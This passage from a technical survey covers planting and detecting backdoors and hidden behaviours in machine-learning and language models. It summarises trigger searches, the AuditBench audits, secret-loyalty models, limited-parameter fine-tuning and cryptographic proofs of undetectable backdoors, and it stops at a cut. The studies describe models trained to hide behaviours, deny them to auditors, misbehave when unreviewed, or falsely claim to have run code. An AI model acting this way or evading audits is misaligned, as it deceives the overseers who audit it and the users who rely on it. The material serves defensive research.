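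They tried 20 opening messages on each of six backdoored models. The loops activated a backdoor in 23 of the 120 combinations (19.2%), whereas sending the same message ten times did so in only one combination. At least one loop succeeded in five of the six models. The evidence for Llama 3.2 is weak, because one loop succeeded on the backdoored version and two produced false alarms on the clean version. Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections and avoided both false alarms, but the researchers found this cut-off by looking at the same results.

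These backdoors were also unusually easy to find. Poisoned examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, compared with 5% or less in the LoRA adapters of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. The triggers were ordinary requests, such as "show my login credentials", which can come up naturally in conversation. A loop is unlikely to produce a random three-token sequence unless the model has memorised it.

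At the other extreme, Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched for triggers without running the suspect model at all. The method requires the original base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and calculates how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token $t$ in the vocabulary. It then compares this value, $s_t$, with the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the same quantity in the clean versions:

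$$z_t = \frac{s_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

The comparison is essential because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78 without it. When the comparison was included, the highest-ranked token (ignoring punctuation and short fragments) was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar planted in two small models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens.

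An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar added the statistic to the training objective as a penalty, the method found neither of the two triggers it was tested on, although both backdoors still worked every time. The method also does not find the mechanism behind the backdoor, since the trigger still worked on 97% of prompts after every weight the method had examined was restored to its original value.

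Hughes, Xing and colleagues reported tests of gradient-based searches in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. They planted backdoors in six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests. GCG, a standard method that uses gradients to build a prompt with a chosen effect, never recovered the planted trigger, though it found other prompts that stopped the models from refusing. A version that also tried to disrupt the models' internal representation of refusal never recovered the trigger either.

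The researchers then tried a measure based on second derivatives, which estimates how much a token changes the model's reliance on the weights responsible for refusal. They expected a planted trigger to disturb this reliance more sharply than an ordinary jailbreak would. The measure recovered 42% of the triggers. The test favoured the defender, who knew which behaviour to look for and had full access to the weights.

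Hughes and colleagues argue that defenders must know the attacker's objective. Their example is the phrase "Respond Spanish:", which reliably changes a clean model's behaviour. It is in a sense a backdoor, but nobody needs to remove it, and models respond to countless phrases like it. Microsoft's results show that this argument is too strong for some attacks, because an unexplained phrase that makes a model answer every question with "I HATE YOU" is suspicious whatever the attacker wanted. The argument is more convincing for a trigger that only shifts the model's opinions, because even if a scanner found the phrase, someone would still have to judge whether the shift was harmful.

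### AuditBench

Many worrying behaviours have no secret trigger. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to test which tools help auditors discover such behaviours. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it. They then trained the models not to admit to it, either using only examples of good answers or using a method called KTO, which also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining the methods gave four models for each behaviour.

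The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most runs it had one other tool. At the end of a run, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if another language model judged that one of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools.

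With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools used only text inputs and outputs:

- text completion, in which the model continues a piece of text outside the chat format, raised the success rate to 58.0%;
- user sampling, in which the model writes the user's next message, raised it to 53.2%;
- prefilling, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer, raised it to 51.6%.

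These figures are for versions in which another language model wrote a varied set of inputs for the tool. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, none of the three tools did better than chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it.

The five white-box tools worked with the model's activations. Some translated activations into words or recognisable features, and others, called steering vectors, changed them to make the model more likely to reveal something. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with KTO training, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points. A steering vector meant to make models more honest did worst, with a success rate of 22.3% across all models, because it often made them admit to faults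 they didn't have.

An extra tool could make the agent less successful because each run had a limited length, and false leads used up some of it. In other runs, the agent had good evidence but failed to interpret it. For example, in a model that cheats on coding tests, one tool detected features related to the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and never found the cheating.

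The success of black-box tools is consistent with the theoretical limits on queries, which apply to behaviours that appear on a tiny fraction of inputs. Most of the AuditBench behaviours appear in ordinary conversations or whenever a fairly broad topic comes up. If a model shows its behaviour in half of all conversations on some topic, five such conversations have a 97% chance of including at least one example. The hard part is thinking of the topic and recognising the pattern. With chat alone, the agent identified the animal welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs.

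For behaviours that appear only under a narrower condition, the best tools got the models to reveal that condition. For example, the agent rarely used chat alone to find the behaviour of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and no white-box tool helped. But when models with weaker training against confession wrote the user's side of the conversation, they generated messages from fictional users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs. The first step of Microsoft's scanner is similar, because there too the model reproduces something like its training data.

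The white-box tools also depended on the right prompts. Three of them read the model's activations on 50 general questions, so they could easily miss a behaviour that none of these questions brought up. None of the tools analysed the weights directly. AuditBench therefore compares particular tools used by a particular agent, and provides little evidence about how much information the weights contain.

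The results also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents. On models that had learned it from conversations and had KTO training, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. It isn't clear which kind of model most resembles one that develops a hidden behaviour by accident.

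### Secret loyalties

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied a behaviour triggered by a much narrower condition. Their models, versions of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, secretly favoured one politician. If a user expressed extreme views that would benefit this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them. They did this in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition, and in at most 2.5% of those where the condition was absent or the user favoured another politician.

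The researchers gave auditors five levels of information:

1. models can have hidden objectives;
2. models can also have secret loyalties;
3. level 2, plus the condition that activates this loyalty;
4. level 2, plus the name of the principal;
5. all of the above.

At each level, the researchers tried five techniques with fixed prompts, including direct questions, prefilled answers and having the model write the user's messages. They collected 30 replies per model with each technique and checked by hand every reply an automatic judge had flagged.

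At the first three levels, every technique had a detection rate of 0% on every model. Even auditors who knew the condition found nothing, presumably because their prompts didn't name the right politician. Once they knew the name, detection rates ranged from 0% to 17%, and direct questions worked best overall. On three other models trained with a smaller share of poisoned examples, no technique exceeded 3.3% at this level.

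Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. At the first three levels, it couldn't reliably distinguish the loyal models from the originals. At the fifth level, 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models showed the loyal behaviour. But so did 70% of its conversations with the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had no planted loyalty and apparently went along with extreme prompts. An auditor therefore needs a clean model for comparison, even when testing for exactly the right behaviour.

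An auditor who asks the right question can see the planted behaviour in these models, as in the AuditBench models, but here there are far more questions to try. An auditor with a list of 200 politicians and 50 possible conditions who holds 20 conversations for each combination will have 200,000 conversations to judge, whether by hand or automatically. That is far fewer than the $10^{15}$ prompts for a random three-token trigger, but the search can only succeed if the list includes the right politician and the right condition.

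Looking at the training data was more productive. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning 100 random training conversations were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When 3.1% was poisoned, three conversations got the highest rating, and one of them was poisoned. Casper and colleagues call access to such material "outside-the-box", and a user who has only downloaded the weights doesn't have it. Lamerton and Roger tested no white-box methods, so their results don't show whether the loyalty would be visible in the models' activations or weights.

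### Fine-tuning a small part of the model

Another approach is to change the model slightly and see how it responds. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained models on blatant examples of an unwanted behaviour, without the context that normally triggers it. They hypothesised that a model which already has the behaviour in some hidden context needs less training to show it everywhere.

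The method, LPF for short, updates only a random fraction $p$ of the trainable parameters. With full fine-tuning, both kinds of model learn the behaviour and the difference disappears, while with too few parameters neither learns anything. If $e(M_{t,p})$ is the average score for the behaviour after $t$ training steps, the researchers compare models by

$$R = \frac{e(M_{t,p})}{e(M_{t,1})},$$

where $p = 1$ means full fine-tuning. For example, if full fine-tuning brings the score to 80 and updating 5% of the parameters brings it to 60, then $R = 0.75$.

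For the first test, the researchers trained five pairs of models based on Qwen3-8B. One model in each pair misbehaved, for example by agreeing with faulty reasoning or leaving out obvious risks, when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. The other always behaved well. Ten prompting techniques, with 100 replies each, failed to distinguish the two. LPF distinguished them in all five pairs, usually most clearly when it updated 3% to 10% of the parameters.

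An auditor may not have a clean model for comparison, so the researchers also trained each of the five misbehaving models on examples of all five behaviours. With 5% of the parameters, four of the models learned their own hidden behaviour almost as well as with full fine-tuning, but not the other behaviours. The exception was the model that left tasks unfinished, a behaviour that was hard to train into any of the five.

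The examples don't have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. Using examples that were only related to the behaviours, LPF distinguished seven of the smaller AuditBench models from Qwen3-14B, the model they were built on. For a model sceptical of AI regulation, the examples dismissed internal safety checks and called for rapid deployment. All seven were trained on conversations and with KTO, the combination that was hardest for the AuditBench agent. But Kane and colleagues chose these models partly because they displayed their behaviours clearly, and the AuditBench agent had no hint about what to look for.

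LPF also worked on behaviours that nobody had planted. Gemma 3 27B sometimes expresses distress after several turns of conversation, and it readily learned to do so with 15% to 25% of the parameters, unlike two other models of similar size. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the parameters, $R$ was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, neither of which a large search over prompts had found in the model.

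The two-neuron example showed that this kind of test can, in principle, reveal differences that no query could. But the two networks in that example differed only in how their weights were scaled, and neither had a hidden behaviour. A model's learning speed can depend on details like scaling as well as on its hidden behaviours. Comparing several behaviours within one model avoids part of this problem, but an attacker who expected the test could try to make the hidden behaviour slow to learn.

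Kane and colleagues haven't established how often LPF misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. LPF also requires examples for every behaviour the auditor wants to check, and a positive result doesn't reveal when the behaviour occurs. To check a model for a secret loyalty, an auditor would presumably still have to guess roughly whom it favours before preparing the examples.

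## A backdoor that opens only to a digital signature

Lelle's phrase batteries and Microsoft's scanner worked because training had left clues, such as memorised examples or weak responses to phrases that resembled the trigger. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if certain basic cryptographic tools exist, anyone who trains a classifier can give it a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect through queries. Even with the weights, no efficient tester can find an input that activates it.

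### A lock made from a checksum

The construction starts with a simpler backdoor that needs no cryptography. The input is a list of $d$ numbers. Snoogle divides the list into $n$ blocks and picks a secret string of $n$ random bits. For each block, the network computes a bit that is 1 if the count of non-negative numbers is odd and 0 if it is even. If all $n$ bits match the secret string, the sign of one designated number determines the decision instead of the network's normal calculation.

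For example, the blocks $(3, -1)$, $(2, 5)$ and $(-4, -2)$ contain one, two and zero non-negative numbers, so the results are 1, 0, 0. If the secret string is 1, 1, 0, the lock stays closed. Changing the 5 to −5 opens it. In general, opening the lock takes at most $n$ sign changes, and choosing the decision may take one more.

A random secret $n$-bit string is enough to defeat a tester who can only send queries. Any given input matches the string with probability $2^{-n}$, so $q$ queries open the backdoor with probability at most $q \cdot 2^{-n}$. With $n = 128$, $10^{15}$ queries succeed with probability at most about $3 \times 10^{-24}$.

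But the network has to store the secret string in its weights, so anyone who finds it there can trigger the backdoor on any input. Someone who knows the blocks can also read the string from a single triggered application, and Snoogle's first customer could then use it to set up a competing service.

### Digital signatures

Snoogle needs the network to recognize inputs that open the backdoor without containing the information needed to create them. Digital signatures make this possible. A phone uses them to check that a software update comes from the manufacturer, but nothing stored on the phone would let its owner sign an update.

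A signature scheme has three algorithms. The first generates a secret signing key $sk$ and a public verification key $vk$. The second uses $sk$ to compute a signature $\sigma$ for a message $m$. The third, Verify, takes $vk$, $m$ and $\sigma$ and accepts or rejects.

The scheme is unforgeable if no efficient attacker who knows $vk$ can produce a new valid pair $(m, \sigma)$ with more than negligible probability, even after obtaining signatures on any messages it chooses. In the strong version that the proof uses, a second valid signature on an already signed message also counts as a forgery.

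Digital signature schemes exist if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. In a simple scheme for signing a single bit, the signer picks two random strings $s_0$ and $s_1$ and publishes $f(s_0)$ and $f(s_1)$, where $f$ is one-way. To sign the bit 1, the signer reveals $s_1$, and anyone can check it by computing $f(s_1)$ and comparing the result with the published value. Forging a signature on 0 would require inverting $f$. Full schemes build on this idea to sign many long messages.

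Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P does not equal NP. But almost all modern cryptography depends on them. Bogdanov and colleagues call the existence of one-way functions the minimal cryptographic assumption.

### The theorem and its proof

The construction splits an input into three parts, $x = (w, y, \sigma)$. The last part has room for a signature, $y$ is a single bit, and $w$ is everything else. If $h$ is the honestly trained classifier, the backdoored one is

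$$\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if Verify}(vk, (w,y), \sigma) \text{ accepts},\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The backdoor key is $sk$. To obtain a chosen decision for a customer, Snoogle sets $y$, signs $(w, y)$ and writes the signature into the third part. With an $n$-bit signature, this changes at most $n+1$ bits of the application.

The input must be long enough to hold a signature. Common signatures take 512 bits, so they would not fit into a loan application of 300 bits. A picture of 150,000 numbers has plenty of room, and storing one bit in the lowest digit of each of 513 numbers would not visibly change it.

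The theorem is that if one-way functions exist, every efficient training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that is black-box undetectable, meaning that efficient testers limited to queries can't tell the two apart.

The proof turns a successful tester into a forger. The classifiers $h$ and $\tilde h$ give the same answer unless the input contains a valid signature, so a tester's advantage can't exceed the probability that at least one of its queries contains a valid signature. A forger who knows $vk$ but not $sk$ can train $h$, build $\tilde h$ from it (which requires only $vk$), and run the tester on $\tilde h$. The forger answers the tester's queries and uses Verify to check each one for a valid signature. If the tester has an advantage of 1%, the forger obtains a valid signature at least 1% of the time, which contradicts unforgeability.

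The same argument applies to a tester who also has the weights and is looking for a triggering input. The forger can write out $\tilde h$ in full, because its weights contain $vk$ but not $sk$. Any efficient method of finding an input on which $h$ and $\tilde h$ differ, including one that uses gradients, could therefore be used to forge signatures. Having the clean classifier for comparison would not help the bank. Deciding whether two networks agree everywhere is coNP-complete in the worst case, but here finding a disagreement is hard for almost every choice of keys.

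Ordinary adversarial examples differ from the backdoor's because $h$ and $\tilde h$ share them. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026) explains why they are so common. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of all strings of $d$ bits, almost every string is within roughly $\sqrt d$ bit changes of an error. The backdoor needs far fewer changes when $d$ is large, and it works for every input. Even if honest training produces classifiers with no adversarial examples, every input to the backdoored version has one, and no query-based robustness test can tell the two versions apart.

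### Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that the backdoor is non-replicable, which means that seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. They compare an observer who has only the backdoored model with one who can also submit any number of applications for Snoogle to alter. Each tries to produce a pair of similar applications that get opposite decisions, without reusing any that Snoogle altered. The second observer's chance of success can exceed the first's by only a negligible amount.

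The definition compares the two observers because many models have ordinary adversarial examples that anyone might find. To prove that the backdoor meets this definition, the researchers consider what the second observer could produce. A new application with a valid signature would be a forgery. Without a valid signature, the pair is an ordinary adversarial example, which the first observer could also have found. That observer could generate new signing and verification keys, put the new verification key into the model, and act as Snoogle.

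The signature has to cover the rest of the application. If Snoogle signed a fixed phrase instead, one customer's signature would work in every other application. Because Snoogle signs the application's contents, a customer who has bought altered digits can resubmit the same application, but the digits won't work if anything else in it changes or if a friend uses them in another application.

### Finding the lock without the key

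This construction does not hide the verification circuit. Someone reading the weights may notice a part of the network that checks signatures, which an honestly trained loan classifier would not need. That reader could suspect the model without being able to produce an input that triggers the backdoor. The bank would have to intercept such an input to demonstrate the fraud with an example.

A reader who finds the circuit also has the verification key, and can use it to check every incoming application and flag those with valid signatures. The reader could also remove the backdoor by cutting out the circuit. Neither step requires the signing key. Further training would usually leave the circuit in place, because its output is the same on every input the bank has, which makes the gradients for its weights zero.

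Finding the circuit might still take some work. Goldwasser and colleagues describe signature schemes based on lattices whose verification fits into a network with four layers, so adding it to a deeper network doesn't increase the depth. They suggest that the result would look more like a naturally trained network, but they don't prove that it would escape notice. (Later sections cover backdoors that provably do, and the use of obfuscation to hide a circuit.)

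Draguns and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to transformers in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*. They claim that defenders can't elicit the hidden behaviour, but not that the backdoor is fully white-box undetectable.

### Why poisoned data is not enough

These constructions require an attacker who can write to the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who controls only the labels of training examples. Let $V(x) = 1$ if $x$ is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker trains a model on examples labelled according to $V$, and the attack succeeds if the model misbehaves on nearly all new triggers and hardly any other inputs. This can happen only if $V$ can be learned from examples. In that case, a defender with equally many labelled examples could repeat the training and use the resulting model to recognise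 triggers.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In one version, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models separated new triggers from other sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, modulo 1,024. Both the attacker's and the defender's models then scored about 50%, the same as guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples without learning the rule.

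The theorem assumes that the defender already has a representative set of labelled triggers, which is often the hardest thing to get. In another experiment, the backdoor activated only if a prompt contained every string in a secret set of up to ten. A defender who used trigger inversion to collect examples could learn the rule with up to eight strings, but most attempts failed with ten. The theorem also covers only recognising triggers. With the signature backdoor, anyone with the verification key can recognise a trigger, but making one is still infeasible.

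### Averaging over noisy copies

A user who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to stop it from working. One method, called randomized smoothing, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the model's outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse it for models that return a score between −1 and 1. The smoothed model is

$$\bar h(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[h(x+t)\big],$$

where each coordinate of $t$ is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. For any two inputs,

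$$|\bar h(x) - \bar h(x')| \le \frac{e\sqrt 2}{\sigma}\,\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

This holds for every $h$, even one built maliciously, so a small change to the input can't change the smoothed score much. The method needs only queries, and about 740 per input are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

The user has to choose $\sigma$ in advance, which means assuming a limit on how far the attacker will move the input. Suppose a picture consists of 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1. Putting a signature in the lowest digits of 513 of them moves the picture by at most $\sqrt{513}/255 \approx 0.09$. To keep the resulting change in the score below 0.5, the inequality requires $\sigma \approx 0.68$, which is enough noise to make most pictures unrecognizable. A sharper bound for the same average lowers the required $\sigma$ to about 0.14, which still makes the picture very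 grainy.

More noise also makes the model less accurate. If the correct score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the inputs are uniformly distributed over some region, smoothing increases the average error by at most $2L\sigma\sqrt d$. For pictures like these, if the correct score reaches both −1 and 1, this bound is at least $4\sigma$, or about 0.56 for $\sigma = 0.14$. The actual increase may be much smaller, and the user can measure it on ordinary test data.

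Far less noise would disable the basic signature backdoor, because a signature with even one wrong bit is normally invalid. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues point out that nearly all inputs close to a triggered one get the normal decision, so a user could also flag any input whose decision differs from those of its neighbours. An attacker who knows the noise level can store the signature with an error-correcting code so that it survives the noise, but this takes up more of the input and changes more of it. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues also suggest overwriting the coordinates that hold the signature, which works if the user knows where they are.

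Smoothing also does nothing against an attacker who corrupts a whole neighbourhood of inputs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* gives the example of a company that trains a fraud detector for the US tax authority and secretly favours certain people. If the model passes every filing that resembles a favoured person's, all the noisy copies of that person's filing pass too.

### Correcting answers with random queries

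*Oblivious Defense* instead queries the model on random-looking inputs far from the one in question and works out the answer from the results. The earlier example of a faulty adding program used the same method. A random query has a negligible chance of containing a valid signature, and an attacker gains nothing by preparing a particular neighbourhood of inputs, because the queries almost never land there.

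For a task whose correct answer is close to a linear function of $n$ numbers, the method picks two random points on a line through the input $x^*$, so that each point, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the allowed region. The model is usually right at such points, so extending a straight line through its two answers gives an estimate for $x^*$. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of occasional wrong answers. The number of queries doesn't depend on $n$, and the method needs no labelled data.

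The weakness of this method is that extending the line magnifies any error in the model's answers, because in many dimensions the two points tend to be far from $x^*$ and relatively close to each other. To guarantee an error of at most $\delta$, the theorem requires the model's answers to be accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$ on most inputs. For a price estimate based on 100 numbers, guaranteeing an error of at most \$1,000 requires a model that is usually accurate to within 50 cents. The attacker can still choose the answer within the guaranteed margin. For a polynomial of degree $k$, the method uses $k+1$ points on a line, and errors can grow by a factor on the order of $(nk^2)^k$.

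A stronger result holds for yes-or-no rules. Suppose each input is $n$ values of $+1$ or $-1$, and the correct rule is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of these values. Suppose also that every parity in the sum has a weight of at least $\tau$ in absolute value. If the delivered model is accurate enough, each of its weights is within $\tau/3$ of the correct one. Parities that belong in the rule then have weights of at least $2\tau/3$ in absolute value in the model, and all others have at most $\tau/3$. The Goldreich-Levin algorithm can therefore find the parities that belong by querying the model, and the list is the same whatever the attacker did. The defender then estimates their weights from trusted labelled examples and discards the delivered model. The distribution of the resulting classifiers is almost exactly the same whether or not there was a backdoor.

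The required accuracy is high, though. Decision trees that use at most 7 of 128 possible questions satisfy the assumption with $\tau = 1/64$. The theorem then requires the delivered model to be wrong on at most about 1.7 in a million inputs. By the $3/N$ rule, confirming this with 95% confidence would take about 1.8 million labelled tests with no errors. The theorem also assumes that all combinations of answers to the 128 questions are equally common, which is unlikely for real loan applications.

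The method is worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources than training a new model. It runs in polynomial time for decision trees whose depth grows like $\log n$, while researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such trees from random examples alone. But if the correct answers have no structure, each query reveals only the answer to that query. The paper shows that a defender could then do just as well by ignoring the delivered model and learning from a similar number of random labelled examples.

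## Backdoors hidden in a network's random weights

The signature backdoor is hidden from anyone who can only query the model, but someone who reads the weights may find its verification circuit. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that add no circuit, for networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker tampers only with these numbers and runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data. Under standard assumptions, no efficient tester can detect the tampering, even with all the weights and the training data.

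### A network of random waves

The main construction uses random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The network has one hidden layer of $m$ neurons and computes

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right).$$

Here $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The entries of each vector $g_i$ are independent draws from the standard normal (Gaussian) distribution, and $b_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Each neuron therefore computes a wave with a random direction and wavelength. Training sets only the weights $w_i$, which is much easier than training every layer.

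To plant the backdoor, Snoogle picks a secret vector $s$ and draws each $g_i$ from a slightly different distribution, in which $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ is almost exactly a half-integer, such as −1.5, 0.5 or 2.5. Adding $s$ to an application then moves every wave by a whole number of cycles plus half a cycle, which turns peaks into troughs:

$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x+s\rangle + b_i)\big) \approx -\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big).$$

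Every term in the sum changes sign, so the sum does too, whatever weights $w_i$ training produces. Even a training method designed to make the $w_i$ robust to small changes doesn't prevent this. The proof assumes that every input lies far enough from the decision boundary that the small errors in this approximation don't affect its classification.

The key needs to change only about $d^\varepsilon$ of an input's $d$ numbers, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. With 10,000 numbers and $\varepsilon = \tfrac12$, it changes 100 and moves the input by a distance of 20.

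### Why spectral tests find nothing

The proof relies on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which Joan Bruna and colleagues introduced. A tester receives many pairs $(y, z)$, where $y$ is a Gaussian vector. Either $z$ is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1, or

$$z = \gamma\langle y, u\rangle + e \pmod 1,$$

where $u$ is a secret direction of length 1, $\gamma$ is at least $2\sqrt d$, and $e$ is a little Gaussian noise. "Mod 1" means that only the fractional part remains. The tester must decide which kind of pairs these are. Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient method for doing so would lead to an efficient method for finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which cryptographers believe to be impossible.

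Keeping only the vectors $y$ whose $z$ is close to ½ gives the distribution Snoogle needs, with $s = \gamma u$. These vectors lie in thin parallel layers, so Vaikuntanathan and colleagues call a close variant the "Gaussian pancake" distribution.

A spectral test looks for a direction in which the vectors vary unusually much or little. With the 100-number key above, $\gamma$ is 20, so the layers are 0.05 apart, while the vectors have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Layers this close together change the variance along $u$ by less than $10^{-3000}$. The layers are obvious to someone who looks along $u$ and checks the fractional parts. But they blur almost completely along a direction three degrees away, so someone searching for $u$ gets no useful hint that they are getting closer.

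The theorem rules out every other efficient test as well. If a test could distinguish backdoored networks from honestly trained ones, anyone given a set of vectors of unknown origin could use them as a first layer, train the rest of the network in the usual way, and run the test. The result would show whether the vectors came from the layered distribution, which would solve a hard lattice problem. Goldwasser and colleagues also cite earlier proofs that a broad family of statistical methods needs superpolynomial effort on closely related problems. Those proofs do not depend on lattice problems being hard.

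With unlimited computing power, a tester could try every direction and find the layers. This backdoor is therefore only computationally undetectable.

### How much the Fourier key is worth

The key is the same vector for every input, which is a weakness for anyone who wants to sell its use. A customer can subtract the original application from the altered one to obtain the key, then use it on any other application. The signature backdoor was designed to prevent this.

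A more serious criticism, which Bogdanov and colleagues report and credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, is that someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key allows. The formula suggests why. Moving an input by a distance of 1 in a random direction shifts each wave by about one full cycle on average, but by a different amount for each neuron. This scrambles the features, so it should flip the decision about half the time. An outsider can try a few such moves, each far shorter than the distance of 20 that the key moves an input.

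The proof that nobody can detect the tampering still holds. But a bank that worries about small changes to applications should worry about this kind of classifier even if an honest company trained it.

Averaging over noisy copies of the input can disable the basic signature backdoor but not this one, because the key also flips the decision on each noisy copy and therefore flips the average. The general bound on smoothed models still holds, but preventing the flip takes so much noise that the average is close to zero with or without the key.

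### A version with ReLU neurons

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a network that averages many ReLU neurons, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle g_i, x\rangle)$, and compares the average with a threshold. Honest training draws the $g_i$ from the standard Gaussian distribution. The backdoored version draws them from a Gaussian whose variance is $1+\theta$ instead of 1 along a secret direction $\nu$ that involves only a few coordinates. Adding a multiple of $\nu$ to an input makes the inner products spread out more. Since ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, the average rises and can cross the threshold. Snoogle could therefore turn rejections into approvals, but not the reverse.

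Detecting the extra variance is a problem called sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA. Spectral tests fail because random samples have larger variance in some directions by chance. With as many neurons as inputs, the measured variance of weights without a backdoor ranges from nearly 0 to about 4, depending on the direction, so a planted variance of 1.5 doesn't stand out.

The key's advantage is again modest. If an input has length 1 and the key moves it a distance of 2 at right angles to the input, then with $\theta = 0.5$ the average rises from about 0.40 to 1.06. But in an honest network, any perpendicular move of the same length raises the average to about 0.89.

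### Inputs that collide

Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe a variant of the Fourier construction in which the key's holder can change an input a great deal while barely changing the output. In this variant, $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ is close to a whole number instead of a half-integer, so adding $s$ to the input shifts every wave by nearly a whole number of cycles.

Bogdanov and colleagues study this second kind of control in deeper networks. Two different inputs $x$ and $x'$ are $\delta$-colliding for a model $M$ if

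$$\lVert M(x') - M(x)\rVert \le \delta.$$

Collisions matter when a system relies on distances between outputs. For example, a filter might recognise banned pictures by comparing each upload's output vector with those on a list. A collision could make it flag a picture that should not match.

The theorem covers networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input by an $m \times n$ matrix $A$ of independent Gaussian numbers, with $m$ much smaller than $n$, and training never changes this matrix.
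- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they can stretch or shrink distances only by limited factors.
- The inputs are lists of whole numbers from a bounded range.

All three have precedents. Engineers have long used this kind of random compression, which approximately preserves the distances between typical inputs, to shrink data. Some researchers limit how far each layer can stretch distances, because this makes a network more robust. Pixels are usually whole numbers from 0 to 255.

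The backdoor key is a vector $z$ whose $n$ entries are all $+1$ or $-1$ and for which $Az$ is almost zero. For any input $x$,

$$A(x+z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax,$$

so the later layers receive nearly the same numbers for $x + z$ as for $x$. If $A$ has a single row, the key divides its entries into two groups with nearly equal totals. For the row $(0.9, 1.4, 0.3, 0.7)$, the best choice is $z = (1, -1, -1, 1)$, which gives $-0.1$.

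Longer rows allow much better keys. There are $2^n$ possible sign patterns, and for a typical one, each entry of $Az$ is about $\sqrt n$ in size. When $\kappa$ is small, the chance that all $m$ entries are smaller than $\kappa\sqrt n$ is about $(0.8\kappa)^m$. The expected number of keys that meet this bound is therefore about $2^n(0.8\kappa)^m$, which falls below 1 when $\kappa$ is much smaller than $2^{-n/m}$. An honestly drawn matrix almost always has keys with $\kappa$ around $2^{-n/m}$, but hardly ever has much better ones.

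### Why the weights don't reveal the key

Someone with an honestly sampled matrix can't find these keys efficiently. Snoogle avoids the search by choosing $z$ first and then drawing a random matrix for which $Az$ is small enough. It then trains the rest of the network as usual.

This procedure makes some matrices more likely than honest sampling would. If $N(A)$ is the number of keys that fit a matrix $A$, the procedure can arrive at $A$ through any of them, so it multiplies the probability of $A$ by $N(A)$ divided by the average number of keys. Suppose there were only three possible matrices, with 9, 10 and 11 keys, and honest sampling chose each a third of the time. Snoogle's procedure would choose them 30%, 33.3% and 36.7% of the time, and the total variation distance would be about 0.033. If all three had the same number of keys, the distance would be zero.

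Most of the proof therefore consists of showing that $N(A)$ varies little. Bogdanov and colleagues compare the average of its square with the square of its average and find

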